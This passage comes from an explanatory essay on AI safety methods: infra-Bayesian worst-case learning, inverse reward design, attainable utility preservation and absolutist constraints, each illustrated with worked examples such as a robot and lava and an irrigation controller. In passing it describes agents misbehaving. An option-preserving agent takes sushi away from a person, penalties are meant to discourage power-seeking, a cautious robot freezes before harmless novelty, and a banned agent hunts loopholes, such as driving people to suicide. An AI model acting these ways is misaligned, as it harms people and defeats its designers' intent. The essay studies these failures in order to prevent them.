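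The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Regret here compares the agent's reward with the best worst-case reward it could have secured if it had known the true sets. For a world with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of the order of

H√(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier bound was H² · (SAT²)^(1/3). The new one grows more slowly with T, but with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps it becomes the lower of the two only after about a billion episodes. Their algorithm is also too slow to use on large problems, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could match the growth rate.

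Kosoy suggests using a similar approach for a city's traffic lights. Drivers may respond unpredictably to a small change in timing, so the system looks for settings that work well even under the worst behaviour the model allows. It may miss settings that would work better for the city's actual drivers.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that combines sets of probabilities with ordinary probabilities. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa start from the problem that the world is too complicated for an agent inside it to describe exactly, so none of the agent's complete hypotheses is true. The agent may still be able to learn a property of the world, such as that every second bit in a sequence is 0, and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and the agent assumes that an opponent, nicknamed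 Murphy, picks the worst of them.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the problem with a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Consider a Bayesian learner that assumes the flips are independent and come from a coin with an unknown bias. At the end of each run of heads, it gives heads a probability of about 2/3 on the next flip, but a run of tails twice as long follows. More data doesn't help, because each run of wrong predictions is twice as long as the last.

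The same article describes a bet in which a player wins 1.1 for a correct answer to a yes-or-no question and loses 1 for a wrong one. There are two possible questions, and the player thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. Bob, a Bayesian, values the bet at 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he accepts. But his opponent, Omega, can predict his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his true expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question and compares the worst cases. Hers is negative if she bets and zero if she refuses, so she refuses. She would also refuse if Omega chose fairly, and would then miss an average gain of 0.05 per bet.

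Worst-case reasoning can lead an agent to abandon its own plans when it receives new information. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". Diffractor and Vanessa consider two possible environments:

| Environment | Coin lands heads, agent says "heads" | Coin lands heads, agent says "tails" | Coin lands tails, agent says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
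| Reverse heads | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, always saying "tails" has expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.75 in the two environments, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin has expected rewards of 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" however the coin lands. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer has a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

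Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording the value the agent expected if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The agent adds this to half the reward still available, because heads had a probability of one half. The worst cases are again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent follows its plan.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also assign ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses and assume the worst only within each one, which helps prevent paralysis. Suppose an irrigation controller allows for the possibility that anything could happen to the field, including total failure under either system. If it puts this possibility into one set with everything else, both systems have a worst case of zero, and it has no basis for choosing. If it gives the possibility a 5 percent probability, flooding is worth 95 and drip irrigation 76,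 so the controller can choose, but it chooses flooding.

The hypothesis protects the field only if it allows more uncertainty about flooding than about drip irrigation. Suppose the engineer admits that she can predict only the first ten harvests and that later ones could be zero. If she applies this to both systems, the worst case is 65.1 for flooding and 52.1 for drip, so the controller still chooses flooding. If long records show that drip irrigation keeps working, its value stays at 80 and the controller chooses it. The engineer can therefore protect the field without knowing about salt, provided she knows which system's future she understands less.

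Infra-Bayesianism also addresses a different problem from Cohen and Hutter's agent. It removes the need for a hypothesis that is both complete and true, but doesn't by itself make exploration safe when mistakes are irreversible. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids unprecedented disasters, but only if one of its complete hypotheses is true.

Most of the work on infra-Bayesianism so far is theoretical. In 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* described the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learning agents as pretty weak. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working example of such an agent. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in a test environment with unknown probabilities. It handles only problems in which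 an action doesn't change the state the agent faces next, so it can't yet represent soil that deteriorates from season to season.

### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent can also be cautious about its reward. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. In their main example, a robot has to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt paths to grass and writes a reward that works well on training maps containing only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then meets lava, which the designer never thought about, and may drive straight across it if it takes the reward literally.

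Inverse reward design applies Bayes' rule to the designer's choice:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is high if the written reward leads to good behaviour on the training maps, as judged by the true reward. Those maps contained no lava, so the designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or deadly. The robot therefore learns about dirt and grass from the written reward, but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

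This uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose it thinks each square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, and a direct route across three such squares scores 4 points more than a detour, before counting the lava, because it is shorter. The lava's expected value is zero, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst plausible reward instead. Under that reward, the direct route scores 4 − 30 = −26 relative to the detour, so the robot takes the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the reward literally.

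The designer doesn't have to foresee lava, but the robot has to be able to distinguish it from the terrain it was trained on. If the robot's description of the ground recorded only slope and hardness, a cooled crust of lava might look like dirt. The irrigation controller's model likewise can't distinguish salty fields from healthy ones. Even if it could, uncertainty about the reward wouldn't help, because the controller mispredicts how many harvests it will get.

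The same caution makes the robot avoid new things that are harmless. If the three unfamiliar squares were a new bridge, it would still take the detour. On a map where every route crosses something new, it might not move at all unless it could ask the designer.

### Paying for lost options

In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve. The agent has its main reward, R, and a set of n auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ is the return the agent could get if it switched to that goal. In state s, the agent scores an action a by

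R(s, a) − λ · (1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the formula takes absolute values, the penalty applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them, which discourages it from acquiring power it doesn't need.

This could protect the neighbours' wells, which the designer forgot to include in the reward. Suppose the controller's model correctly predicts that flooding will dry them up. Three auxiliary goals concern different uses of the region's land and water. Flooding changes their attainable values by 40, 29 and 0, an average of 23, while drip irrigation changes them by an average of 2. If the controller pays the penalty once, when it installs a system, the totals are:

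| λ | Flooding | Drip | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | Flooding |
| 0.5 | 88.5 | 79 | 0 | Flooding |
| 5 | −15 | 70 | 0 | Drip |
| 50 | −1,050 | −20 | 0 | Do nothing |

The goals only need to depend on something that flooding damages, so none of them has to mention wells. But the designer still has to choose λ, and if it is too high, the controller installs nothing and the crops get no irrigation.

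Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to a goal required pushing a box into a corner, from which the agent could never retrieve it. The penalised agent took a longer route that left the box movable. Randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce this kind of behaviour, even though they contained no information about what the designers valued.

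In 2020, Turner and other colleagues used the method in SafeLife, a set of larger environments in which patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This is good evidence that a designer doesn't have to list every valuable object, at least in a simulated world where the agent can learn from repeated damage.

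Preserving options can also make an agent interfere with people. In the same year, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied agents that earn extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks. In their example, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. Once the person has eaten it, no future task can involve that sushi, so the agent has a reason to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by comparing the agent's options with those it would have had under a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi under that policy too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them.

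The baseline must be safe. For a car on a motorway, doing nothing could cause a crash. The agent must also predict, or have learned from experience, how its actions affect the auxiliary goals. The original controller's model does not include salt, so the controller would predict that a flooded field stays suitable for every crop, and the penalty would omit the damage to the soil.

### Absolute constraints

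Another approach is to forbid certain acts however much value the agent expects from them. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that this protects against errors that designers can't identify in advance. If an AI calculates that killing millions of people would be best, the calculation is far more likely to reflect a fault in its goals than to be correct. A ban on killing would stop the AI even if nobody had found the fault.

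Almost every action carries some risk, so an agent that must never risk a death could not drive to a supermarket. Barrington therefore gives each breach of a duty a negative weight and multiplies that weight by the breach's probability. The agent rounds the result, prefers the action with the smallest rounded breach and uses expected value only to break ties. For example, suppose killing one person has a weight of −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A 1 percent risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 1 percent risk of killing a thousand people has an expected weight of −10, and no benefit can justify it if a safer action is available. A rule that ignored all probabilities of 1 percent or less would treat the two risks alike.

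Small risks can still add up, as with the landslides on 200 farms. If each landslide would kill one person, the expected deaths from each installation round to zero, but the expected total across all the farms is one death. Barrington suggests rounding more finely for an agent that has already taken risks, but this works only if someone keeps a shared count of the risks taken across all 200 farms.

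Absolute constraints also conflict with Savage's axioms. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Pulling the trigger kills her but prevents many other deaths if the loaded chamber is in position, and only frightens her if it isn't. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He shouldn't pull the trigger if he knows the chamber is loaded, because he would be killing Amber, or if he knows it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But if he doesn't know, the risk of killing her is only 1 percent and rounds to zero, so he should pull it to save the others.

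Barrington replies that this isn't irrational for someone who cares about duties as well as outcomes. It does mean that free information can lead to worse results, which an expected-utility maximiser never expects. For example, if Ronnie checks the chamber and finds it loaded, he lets the others die.

Designers could train such an agent by punishing it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result is good. For instance, it would lose reward for prescribing a headache pill with a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, whether or not the patient survived. They could instead train a separate system to veto dangerous proposals. Barrington stresses that in either case the designers must specify the ban well, because the agent will have an incentive to find loopholes. For example, an AI forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

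The wording of a ban also determines how much the agent has to foresee. A ban on ruining soil would not restrain the original irrigation controller, because its model predicts no damage from flooding. A ban on flooding would work without that prediction, but the engineer would need a reason to single out flooding. She could forbid every permanent change to a field without knowing anything about salt. But the drip system is also a permanent change, so the controller would use neither flooding nor drip irrigation.
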